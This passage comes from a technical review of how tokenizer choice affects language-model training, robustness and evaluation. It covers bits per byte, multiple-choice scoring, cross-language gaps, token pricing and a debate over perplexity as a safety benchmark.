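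| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Reasoning, 350M | Reasoning, 2.7B | Translation errors, 350M | Translation errors, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 49.0 | 55.3 | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 48.8 | 55.6 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 48.9 | 55.9 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 49.2 | 56.0 | 8.7 | 6.8 |

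Six tokenizers make 15 pairs. The small and large models agreed on which tokenizer was better for translation in 14 of those pairs. They agreed in only ten pairs on English multiple-choice tests and in seven on English summaries, about what chance would give. The tokenizer's effect was therefore consistent across model sizes in translation but not on the English tasks.

The small model translated better with Aya 23's multilingual tokenizer than the large model did with GPT-2's. The comparison slightly favours the small model, because Aya 23's large vocabulary brings it to 566 million parameters. But vocabulary size can't be the main reason for the differences in translation, because Phi-3-mini's tokenizer has the smallest vocabulary of the six and ranked first for Czech, German and Russian. That tokenizer, which Llama 2 also uses, has character-based tokens that may have helped with unfamiliar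 scripts.

Published tokenizers differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which feature matters. In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) separated two of these features, a tokenizer's goal and how it searches for a vocabulary. BPE's goal is to use as few tokens as possible, and it builds its vocabulary by merging. Unigram's goal is to make the text as probable as possible under a simple model that ignores context, and it starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it. They designed two new methods that combine each goal with the other search method. The table shows results for models with a billion parameters and vocabularies of 128,000 tokens. The English columns come from models trained only on English, and the Chinese columns from models trained on five languages.

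| Goal and search | English, bits per byte | English grammar test | Chinese, bits per byte | Chinese grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tokens, merging (BPE) | 0.779 | 80.5% | 1.246 | 79.9% |
| Few tokens, pruning | 0.782 | 81.6% | 1.343 | 71.8% |
| High probability, merging | 0.780 | 79.9% | 1.244 | 80.3% |
| High probability, pruning (Unigram) | 0.787 | 81.8% | 1.358 | 72.8% |

Merging gave lower bits per byte than pruning in almost every comparison, whatever the goal. The gap between the best and worst methods was about 1% in English and 9% in Chinese. A tokenizer that helps a model predict text doesn't always help it with grammar. On the grammar tests, pruning did slightly better in English and much worse in Chinese, and the results for German, Spanish and Turkish were mixed.

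### Effects by language

The largest controlled study of multilingual tokenizers is *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, October 2026), which compares 123 models trained with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, each model has 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same mixture of 31 languages, mathematics and code. Nearly all the tokenizers have about 128,000 tokens, so vocabulary size explains little of the difference between them.

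In all 31 languages, bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than between repeated runs with the same tokenizer. But the ranking of tokenizers often differed between languages. On average, about 71% of tokenizer pairs ranked in the same order in any two languages, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 16 different tokenizers came first in at least one language. Languages with less training text tended to be more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer (a rank correlation of −0.52 between a language's share of the text and its spread in bits per byte across tokenizers). Chinese was an exception, with a large share of the text and the largest spread.

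Meister and colleagues also varied the languages used to train the tokenizers. Leaving a language out raised its bits per byte in every case, by 0.264 for Chinese and 0.088 for Korean. When they replaced a tokenizer trained on the six languages with the most text with one trained on all 31, results improved in 30 languages, and the change in English was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

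Languages with little training text did worse when they were given a larger share of the vocabulary. The researchers gave all languages except English equal weight in five tokenizers, and the average for the 15 languages with the smallest original weights got worse in all five. They then gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's text to the languages with the least model training text. Tamil received the largest share and had the largest rise, 0.267 bits per byte.

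They suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn vectors for all the extra tokens. Their models normally went through the training data two or three times. When they used a larger dataset without repetition, the rise for Tamil was only 0.14. A language can therefore have too many vocabulary tokens for its amount of training text, as well as too few.

This is the closest controlled parallel to Llama 3's added block, which has a similar mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The Tamil result makes it more plausible that a lack of training examples causes the drop in copying accuracy. But the researchers measured how well the models predict ordinary sentences, and did not test copying or examine the extra tokens' vectors.

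Other researchers could now do that. In *Tokenizer ablations*, Meister (cmeister on Hugging Face) released 220 models from this and related studies, covering 94 tokenizers.

| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1.27 billion | 9.2 billion | Standard mixture |
| 69 | 1.27 billion | 20 billion | More mathematics and code |
| 18 | 0.60 billion | 3.5 billion | Standard mixture |
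| 18 | 0.38 billion | 3.5 billion | Standard mixture |
| 18 | 0.22 billion | 3.5 billion | Standard mixture |

The models in each group were trained on the same documents in the same order. The source datasets are public, so researchers could count how often each token occurred and compare that with how reliably a model copies it. Some tokenizers were trained on text that weighted all languages equally, so they should contain many tokens that were common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's.

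Meister left out models whose tokenizers turned out to be faulty. One group of tokenizers had deleted line breaks, and another had split accents and vowel signs from their letters in scripts such as Bengali and Thai. Researchers who don't check for errors like these can mistake them for effects of the tokenizer's design.

### Misspellings and unusual characters

Altıntaş and colleagues designed TokSuite to test changes in spelling and formatting that leave a text's meaning intact but change its tokens. The fourteen models learned from 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The test has about 5,000 items, made by altering simple questions that most of the models answer correctly. For each kind of change, the score is the relative loss of accuracy:

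(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

For example, a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 0.25. The table shows six of the fourteen models. "Noise" means typing errors, missing spaces and similar damage. "Styled characters" are special Unicode symbols that look like decorated letters.

| Tokenizer | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled characters | Average over all changes |
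|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Most of the averages are close together, and many of the items are variations of the same 40 questions, so the exact ranking means little. Styled characters are the clear exception. XGLM loses far less accuracy on them than the other models because its tokenizer converts them to ordinary letters before splitting the text, but this also means it can never write them.

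TokenMonster did best overall, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and its developer built it from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it helps to split a word the same way wherever it appears. TokenMonster, unlike most tokenizers, does so whether or not a space comes before the word. The researchers did not test this explanation separately. The TokenMonster model was also less accurate than others on the unaltered questions.

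A small error such as a missing space can do a lot of damage. The Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" means "number of days", but without the space, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which hides both words. Larger models still had such problems. With this tokenizer, the average loss was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at one billion and 0.22 at seven billion.

### Predicting performance from the tokenizer

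Training a model for every candidate tokenizer is expensive, so developers would like to pick a good one by measuring the tokenizer alone. A common measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Ali and colleagues found that low fertility correlated with better results on non-English tasks, but found no clear pattern in English.

Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 such measures on 159 models in nine languages. They used the fourteen TokSuite models, 45 English models from earlier research, and 100 new single-language models with vocabularies of about 8,000 to 115,000 tokens. The models have between 130 million and roughly two billion parameters, and they were tested on 48 benchmarks.

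None of the measures reliably predicted performance. Across all models and tasks, 19 of them had a statistically significant correlation with the scores, but the strongest was 0.27, for the number of tokens that begin with a space. That measure explained about 7% of the variation in scores, and no combination of two measures explained more than 9%. Almost every measure had a correlation above 0.5 with at least one task and below −0.5 with another.

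Their new measure shows how misleading a single set of models can be. It scores whether tokens are coherent strings with natural boundaries, and a higher score should mean a better tokenizer. In the TokSuite models, its correlation with average English performance was −0.85, which was stronger than that of any existing measure but in the wrong direction. The relationship disappeared in the 100 new models.

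Meister and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which of two tokenizers would give lower bits per byte, based on nine measures. It was right for 89% of pairs that included a tokenizer from a family it had not seen. Accuracy fell to about 74% when they used one overall value for each measure instead of one per language.

Several differences can explain the gap. Meister and colleagues predicted bits per byte, which varies less from run to run than scores on small benchmarks. They did this for models with the same architecture and nearly the same vocabulary size, and measured each language separately. Lopardo and colleagues looked for a relationship that holds across different sets of models, which is much harder to find. The two results are compatible if such measures can help a developer choose between tokenizers for one planned model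 but do not identify a good tokenizer in general.

Some of the predictive power may also come from how researchers match the models. When models train on the same number of tokens, a tokenizer that packs more text into each token gives its model more text to learn from. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for this in four ways, the link between compression and bits per byte remained significant in only one.

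### Small averages and large exceptions

Changing the tokenizer moves average scores by only a few points in most of these studies. Lopardo and colleagues found a 4.5-point gap between the best and worst TokSuite models, averaged over five languages. On a single analogy benchmark, scores ranged from 36% to 82%.

Average loss can understate a tokenizer's effect on a task, partly because a tokenizer affects some strings much more than others. Lesci and colleagues estimate that, in their largest model, giving certain words their own tokens makes those words 2.7 times as probable. If such words make up 1% of a text, the average loss per word falls by only 0.01 nats, but the same change could determine whether the model succeeds at a task that depends on them.

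The choice of tokenizer affects languages unevenly for a similar reason. All the common tokenizers have tokens for frequent English words, so switching between them changes little in English, but many have few tokens for Chinese or Tamil. When Meister and colleagues trained a tokenizer on English alone, average bits per byte across 31 languages rose by only 0.039, although leaving Chinese out of the tokenizer's training data typically raised the figure for Chinese by almost seven times as much.

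Gains on some tasks can also cancel out losses on others. The SuperBPE model scored 20.5 points higher than the BPE model on an easy science quiz but 6.4 points lower on predicting the last word of a passage. Some exceptions are partly due to chance, because comparing dozens of models on dozens of tests will produce a few extreme results.

A test of average performance could therefore miss the copying problem in Llama 3. The added block is more than a fifth of the vocabulary, but its tokens are rare in English text, so even a large drop in copying accuracy on them would hardly affect the score on an English benchmark.

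## Comparing models whose tokenizers differ

Developers measure many things about a language model in tokens, such as its prediction loss, the length of text it can read and its price. But a token covers a different amount of text in each vocabulary, so these figures are hard to compare between models. Some test scores also depend on how the tokenizer splits the questions and answers.

### Loss per token and bits per byte

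Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text. Model A's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 2.0 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Model B's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 2.4 nats per token.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Total in bits | Bits per byte |
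|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 2.0 nats | 500 nats | 721 | 0.72 |
| Model B | 200 | 2.4 nats | 480 nats | 692 | 0.69 |

Model B predicts the text better, even though its loss per token is 20% higher. Its tokens are harder to predict because each covers five bytes instead of four, but the text contains fewer of them.

The probability P that a model gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so −ln P is the total loss. If the text has T tokens and the average loss is ℓ nats, then −ln P = Tℓ. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and dividing by the text's length in bytes, B, gives

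bits per byte = Tℓ / (B ln 2) = −log₂ P / B.

The last expression contains no token count, only the length of the text and the probability of the sequence, so the tokenizer no longer affects the unit.

A program using a model's predictions could compress the text to that model's total in bits. It could compress the 1,000 bytes to about 90 bytes with Model A and about 87 with Model B.

Perplexity is e^ℓ, so it has the same problem as loss per token. Here it is 7.4 for Model A and 11.0 for Model B. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose a version that controls for tokenization. Using it, they found that Llama Scout did substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters (those used for each token).

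Bits per byte works for comparing models on the same text, but not for comparing languages. UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Thai character, and the first of those three is easy to predict in Thai text. Suppose a model needs 0.8 bits per byte for an English sentence of 60 bytes and 0.4 for its Thai translation of 180 bytes. The Thai figure is half the English one, but the sentence takes 72 bits in Thai and 48 in English. For translated texts, total bits per sentence is a better measure.

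The formula also assumes that the tokenizer preserves the text. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorated characters to ordinary letters, so the model predicts an easier text than the original. Dividing its loss by the number of bytes in the original text would make the model look better than it is.

Both models should also have the same amount of preceding text. If each gets 2,000 tokens of context, the one with longer tokens has more text to base its predictions on.

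### One string, many segmentations

Bits per byte normally uses the probability of a single token sequence, the one the tokenizer produces. But the model could also write the same string with other tokens. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) gives the example of "Queue", which one vocabulary can split into "Q", "ue" and "ue" or into "Qu", "e" and "ue". The probability of the string s is the sum over every token sequence τ that spells it:

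P(s) = Σ P(τ).

None of the terms is negative, so using only one of them can understate the string's probability but never overstate it. If a model gives the standard sequence for "Queue" a probability of 2% and all the other sequences a combined 0.05%, the string's true probability is 2.05%. The usual score, which counts only the standard sequence, overstates the model's loss on the string by about 0.04 bits.

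Calculating the full sum is rarely practical. A ten-letter word has up to 512 segmentations, and each further word multiplies the number. The model's predictions depend on which tokens came before, so it has to process each segmentation separately. Researchers can estimate the sum from a sample of segmentations, but this takes many extra runs.

The error should usually be small, because a model trained almost entirely on standard segmentations should give the others little probability. But it can matter when two models have close scores. If other segmentations add 1% to the probability of every word, and a word with its space takes six bytes, the correction is about 0.0024 bits per byte, which is larger than the 0.0017 difference between the BPE and SuperBPE models of equal size in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A model that reads and writes single bytes has one possible sequence for each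 string and needs no correction, so the usual score slightly favours it.

### The debate over perplexity as a safety measure

The choice of unit became relevant to AI policy in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the plan from the perspective of Anthropic, a competitor. Under this plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

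OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

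Using the same text for every model does not make the figures comparable if the tokenizer changes. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the chart's log-perplexity as a loss per token, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability of each target token. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change of vocabulary from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o.

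Even a small uncorrected change in token count could matter for the earlier years. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's chart as about 0.90. If o200k splits the test code into 2.4% fewer tokens than cl100k, the loss per token rises by about 0.022 even though the model predicts the code equally well. That increase would hide a year of progress at the 2022 to 2025 rate.

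A correction of this size would explain only part of the acceleration. It would raise the average yearly improvement before 2026 from 0.022 to roughly 0.03, so the recent rate would be about five times the earlier one instead of seven. A tokenizer change would have to increase the number of tokens by about 21% to look like a year of progress at the recent rate. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's broader worry that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

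Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Faisal reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the curve's height cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Comparing the curves' shapes can also mislead, because a tokenizer change within one company's series can alter the shape. If a new tokenizer turns the same text into 31% more tokens, loss per token drops by almost a quarter even if the model predicts the text no better.

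O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that models of identical capacity will have very different losses if one uses single bytes and the other uses a large vocabulary. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of this difference, though some can remain because the tokenizer also affects what a model learns. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, it is acceptable if the numbers are not comparable between companies at first, since the trend within each model family matters most. This is reasonable as long as a family keeps its tokenizer or the company corrects for tokenizer changes.

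A binding limit on loss would make the choice of unit more important. If a company had to keep its model's loss per token above some value, it could switch to a tokenizer with longer tokens and satisfy the rule with a better model. A limit in bits per byte would prevent this, but companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

Better units would not answer the objection that loss measures only pretraining. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* makes a similar comparison of open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity after pretraining, capability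 scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data.

### Scores on random tokens

When a copying test draws random tokens from each model's own vocabulary, the models are tested on different tokens. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable, even though a percentage looks easier to compare than a loss. Suppose several models copy ordinary tokens with 98% accuracy and tokens from an added block with 85% accuracy. These accuracies are invented, but the first two vocabulary sizes in the table are those of GPT-4 and Llama 3, excluding special tokens.

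| Ordinary tokens | Added tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,256 | 0 | 98.0% |
| 100,256 | 27,744 | 95.2% |
| 100,256 | 55,488 | 93.4% |

The models are equally good at copying each kind of token and could use the same copying mechanism. But the second model's error rate is more than twice the first's, because its test includes more tokens that are hard to copy. A developer could raise the second model's score by deleting the added tokens. This would make the model less efficient in other languages without improving its copying.

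Giving both models the same text solves part of this problem, provided the text isn't an arbitrary string of tokens from one model's vocabulary. If a test joins GPT-4o's tokens "ikt" and "oken" and gives GPT-4 the resulting text, GPT-4's tokenizer divides it differently, and may split the target token or merge it with its neighbour.

Whole words with a space in front are safer to use in these comparisons. Most tokenizers separate such words before merging starts, so a word that has its own token in both vocabularies normally stays one token whatever order the words are in. Niu and colleagues' test with common English words nearly meets this condition, so it is better suited to comparing Pythia with Llama than averages over their whole vocabularies are.

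### Scoring multiple-choice answers

Researchers often test a base model on multiple-choice questions by calculating the probability of each answer given the question and choosing the most probable one. The standard score is log P(a | q), the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in answer a given question q. Long answers tend to have lower sums, so some tests divide the sum by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes.

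Suppose a question asks for the capital of Iceland and the options include Oslo and Reykjavik. "Oslo" is one token with a log probability of −3.0. "Reykjavik" is three tokens under one tokenizer and one token under another, with a total log probability of −3.6 in both cases.

| Score | Oslo | Reykjavik, three tokens | Reykjavik, one token | Choice with each tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −3.0 | −3.6 | −3.6 | Oslo, Oslo |
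| Per token | −3.0 | −1.2 | −3.6 | Reykjavik, Oslo |
| Per byte | −0.75 | −0.40 | −0.40 | Reykjavik, Reykjavik |

Each city has the same probability under both models, but the per-token rule marks one model right and the other wrong. This rule favours words that the tokenizer splits, because the last pieces of a word are often easy to predict. The other two rules give the same result with both tokenizers.

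The per-byte rule finds the right answer here because that answer is long, so the rule isn't correct in general. It would also wrongly favour Reykjavik in a question about Norway if the probabilities were close enough. The sum and the per-byte score have opposite biases, so reporting both is sensible. If the two rules rank two models differently, the test does not clearly favour either model.

The space before the answer also needs care. If a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the scored text begins with a space, most tokenizers can use their usual token for " Oslo". If the prompt already ends with the space, the answer has to begin with the rarer token for "Oslo" with no space. Two test programs that place the space differently can therefore give the same model different scores on the same question.

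Another option is to list the answers in the prompt with letters and score only "A", "B", "C" or "D". Each letter is normally a single token, so the length of the answers no longer affects the score. But *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that models can prefer certain letters whatever the question. It also cites a study in which different ways of scoring the same benchmark gave results that differed by more than ten percentage points.

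### ParaEval and the gap between languages

Janeiro and colleagues tested whether these scoring rules measure knowledge fairly across languages. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens of English, and a second set of the same sizes on a machine translation of that text into Spanish. If the translation preserved the content, models of the same size should have learned the same facts.

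Llama's usual tokenizer splits Spanish into more tokens than English, so with a fixed number of training tokens, the Spanish models would have had less text to learn from. The researchers built a separate 128,000-token vocabulary for each language, with about 5.0 characters per token in English and 5.1 in Spanish, which made the tokenizer less likely to explain differences between the models.

The table shows how the one-billion-parameter models did on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is log P(a | q) − log P(a), where q is the question and a is the answer. Subtracting the answer's log probability without the question gives common phrases less of an advantage.

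| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Per character | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
| Per token | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
| PMI | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |
| Model writes the answer | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

The Spanish model did worse than the other model under every scoring rule but equally well when it wrote its own answers. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that the two models have about the same amount of knowledge, and that the gap comes from the wording of the answer options. The last row supports this only moderately, because the test requires an exact match with a reference answer. It therefore rejects correct answers that are worded differently and may miss a real difference in knowledge.

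The experiment was designed to exclude the penalty for languages that tokenizers split into many pieces, so the 8-point gap should not be read as a measure of that penalty. Token counts may still explain some of the increase from 5.3 to 8.0, because two tokenizers can produce matching counts on ordinary text but different counts on short answers. The table does not show how large the penalty would be with an ordinary tokenizer.

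Fragmentation alone does not necessarily change a per-token ranking. If a tokenizer splits every option in a language into twice as many tokens without changing the option's total probability, every per-token score halves and the same option still ranks first. The ranking can change when the tokenizer splits some options more than others.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced the correct answer with whichever paraphrase the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest English model on ARC-Easy, and by about 14 points for the two larger ones on the harder ARC-Challenge. Paraphrasing only the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. Some of this change is automatic, because the model is more likely to choose an option scored by the best of several wordings when the others have only one.

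Their method, ParaEval, gives every option the same chance. Another language model writes about five paraphrases of each answer, and the test scores each option by its most probable version:

score of option i = max over j of log P(aᵢⱼ | q).

This reduced the differences between models trained on the same knowledge by 14 to 96%, depending on the benchmark and model size. The problem also appears in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

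ParaEval might also help when the original answer contains an under-trained token, since a paraphrase might avoid it. But a proper name often has no good alternative, and the score still uses summed log probabilities, which favour short paraphrases. Janeiro and colleagues matched their tokenizers, so they did not test this use.

### Context lengths, output limits and prices

In July 2026, the software company Playcode counted how many tokens different models' tokenizers produce from the same 2,888-character file of TypeScript code. The table uses the counts from Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*. The last column assumes a price of $5 per million tokens for every model, to show the effect of the tokenizer alone.

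| Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token | Cost of a million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 4.24 | $1.18 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.02 | $1.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.66 | $1.36 |
| Claude, previous | 898 | 3.22 | $1.55 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 2.45 | $2.04 |

Claude's newest tokenizer produces 31% more tokens for this file than the previous one, near the top of the 1.0 to 1.35 times range that Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.7. If the price per token stays the same, processing this code costs 31% more. These figures come from a single file, and the gap between tokenizers depends on the kind of text. According to Playcode, the newest Claude tokenizer produces about 1.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5.x's for English prose and 1.73 times as many for TypeScript.

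The same change reduces how much text fits in a context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once. A window of one million tokens holds about 3.2 million characters of this code with Claude's previous tokenizer and 2.5 million with the newest. A test that fills each model's window to the same number of tokens would be easier for the newer model, which would have less text to search.

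A limit on output tokens can make a capable model fail. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the previous tokenizer allows about 25,700 characters of such code and the newest about 19,600. A program of 22,000 characters would therefore fit with the previous tokenizer but be cut off with the newest, and an automatic test would mark it wrong. Researchers can set the limit in characters or make it high enough that hardly any answers reach it. Either way, they should report how many answers were cut off.

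Token counts are also a poor measure of training data, because the TokSuite models saw very different amounts of text in the same number of tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts of text to check their decision to use equal token counts.

Splitting text into more tokens may improve a model's answers, because the model performs a round of computation for each token and so does more computation per character. A model that uses more tokens for the same text can also cost less overall if it solves a task with less text or fewer attempts. Cost per completed task reflects these differences, unlike price per million tokens.

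### A protocol for comparing two models

The simplest fair way to start comparing how well Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-12B copy text is to list strings that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Most of these are whole words with a leading space. The researcher gives both models the same prompts and tokenizes each complete prompt to check that every string is still one token. This keeps the text and the number of tokens equal. But the shared strings are mostly common English words and pieces of code, so the test leaves out most of the tokens in Llama's added block.

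Shared strings can still differ in how often they occurred in each model's training. The researcher should count tokens in the tokenized training text rather than strings in the raw text, because a string may occur often but mostly inside longer tokens. This is possible for Pythia, but for Llama the researcher can only estimate the counts, for example from similar public text or from Land and Bartolo's indicators.

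The researcher also has to decide whether to match tokens by their share of the training text or by how many times they occur in it. A token that makes up one millionth of the text would occur about 300,000 times in Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, but 15.6 million times in the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Matching by share compares how the models handle equally rare tokens, while matching by count tests how well they learn from the same number of examples. Tokens matched either way can still differ in meaning, script or length.

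Researchers should report results separately for whole words, word fragments, incomplete characters and added tokens, and for each script. An average can hide a failure on rare tokens, as perplexity does. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources, found that the most common strings largely determine perplexity. If researchers need one overall score, they should use the same group weights for both models, regardless of each group's share of either vocabulary.

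Reporting results separately for each group requires enough prompts in each one. With 1,000 prompts per model and an accuracy near 95%, chance typically produces a difference of about one percentage point, so a gap of less than two points is weak evidence of a real difference. Testing more groups also makes a large accidental difference more likely, so the researcher should choose the groups before running the test. Some groups exist in only one model. For example, Pythia has no added block, so its score does not measure how well it would have copied Llama's added tokens.

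A foreign word may be one token for Llama and six for Pythia. In such cases, the researcher can give both models the same foreign-language text and measure how accurately they reproduce it byte by byte. This compares the complete systems, not their copying of single tokens. Bytes also suit the other measurements, since prediction can be scored in bits per byte, and context and output can be set to equal numbers of bytes. Using bytes does not make languages comparable, correct for unused segmentations or undo the tokenizer's influence on training. If Llama does better, its larger training set could still be the cause, and ruling that out would require models that differ only in their tokenizers.
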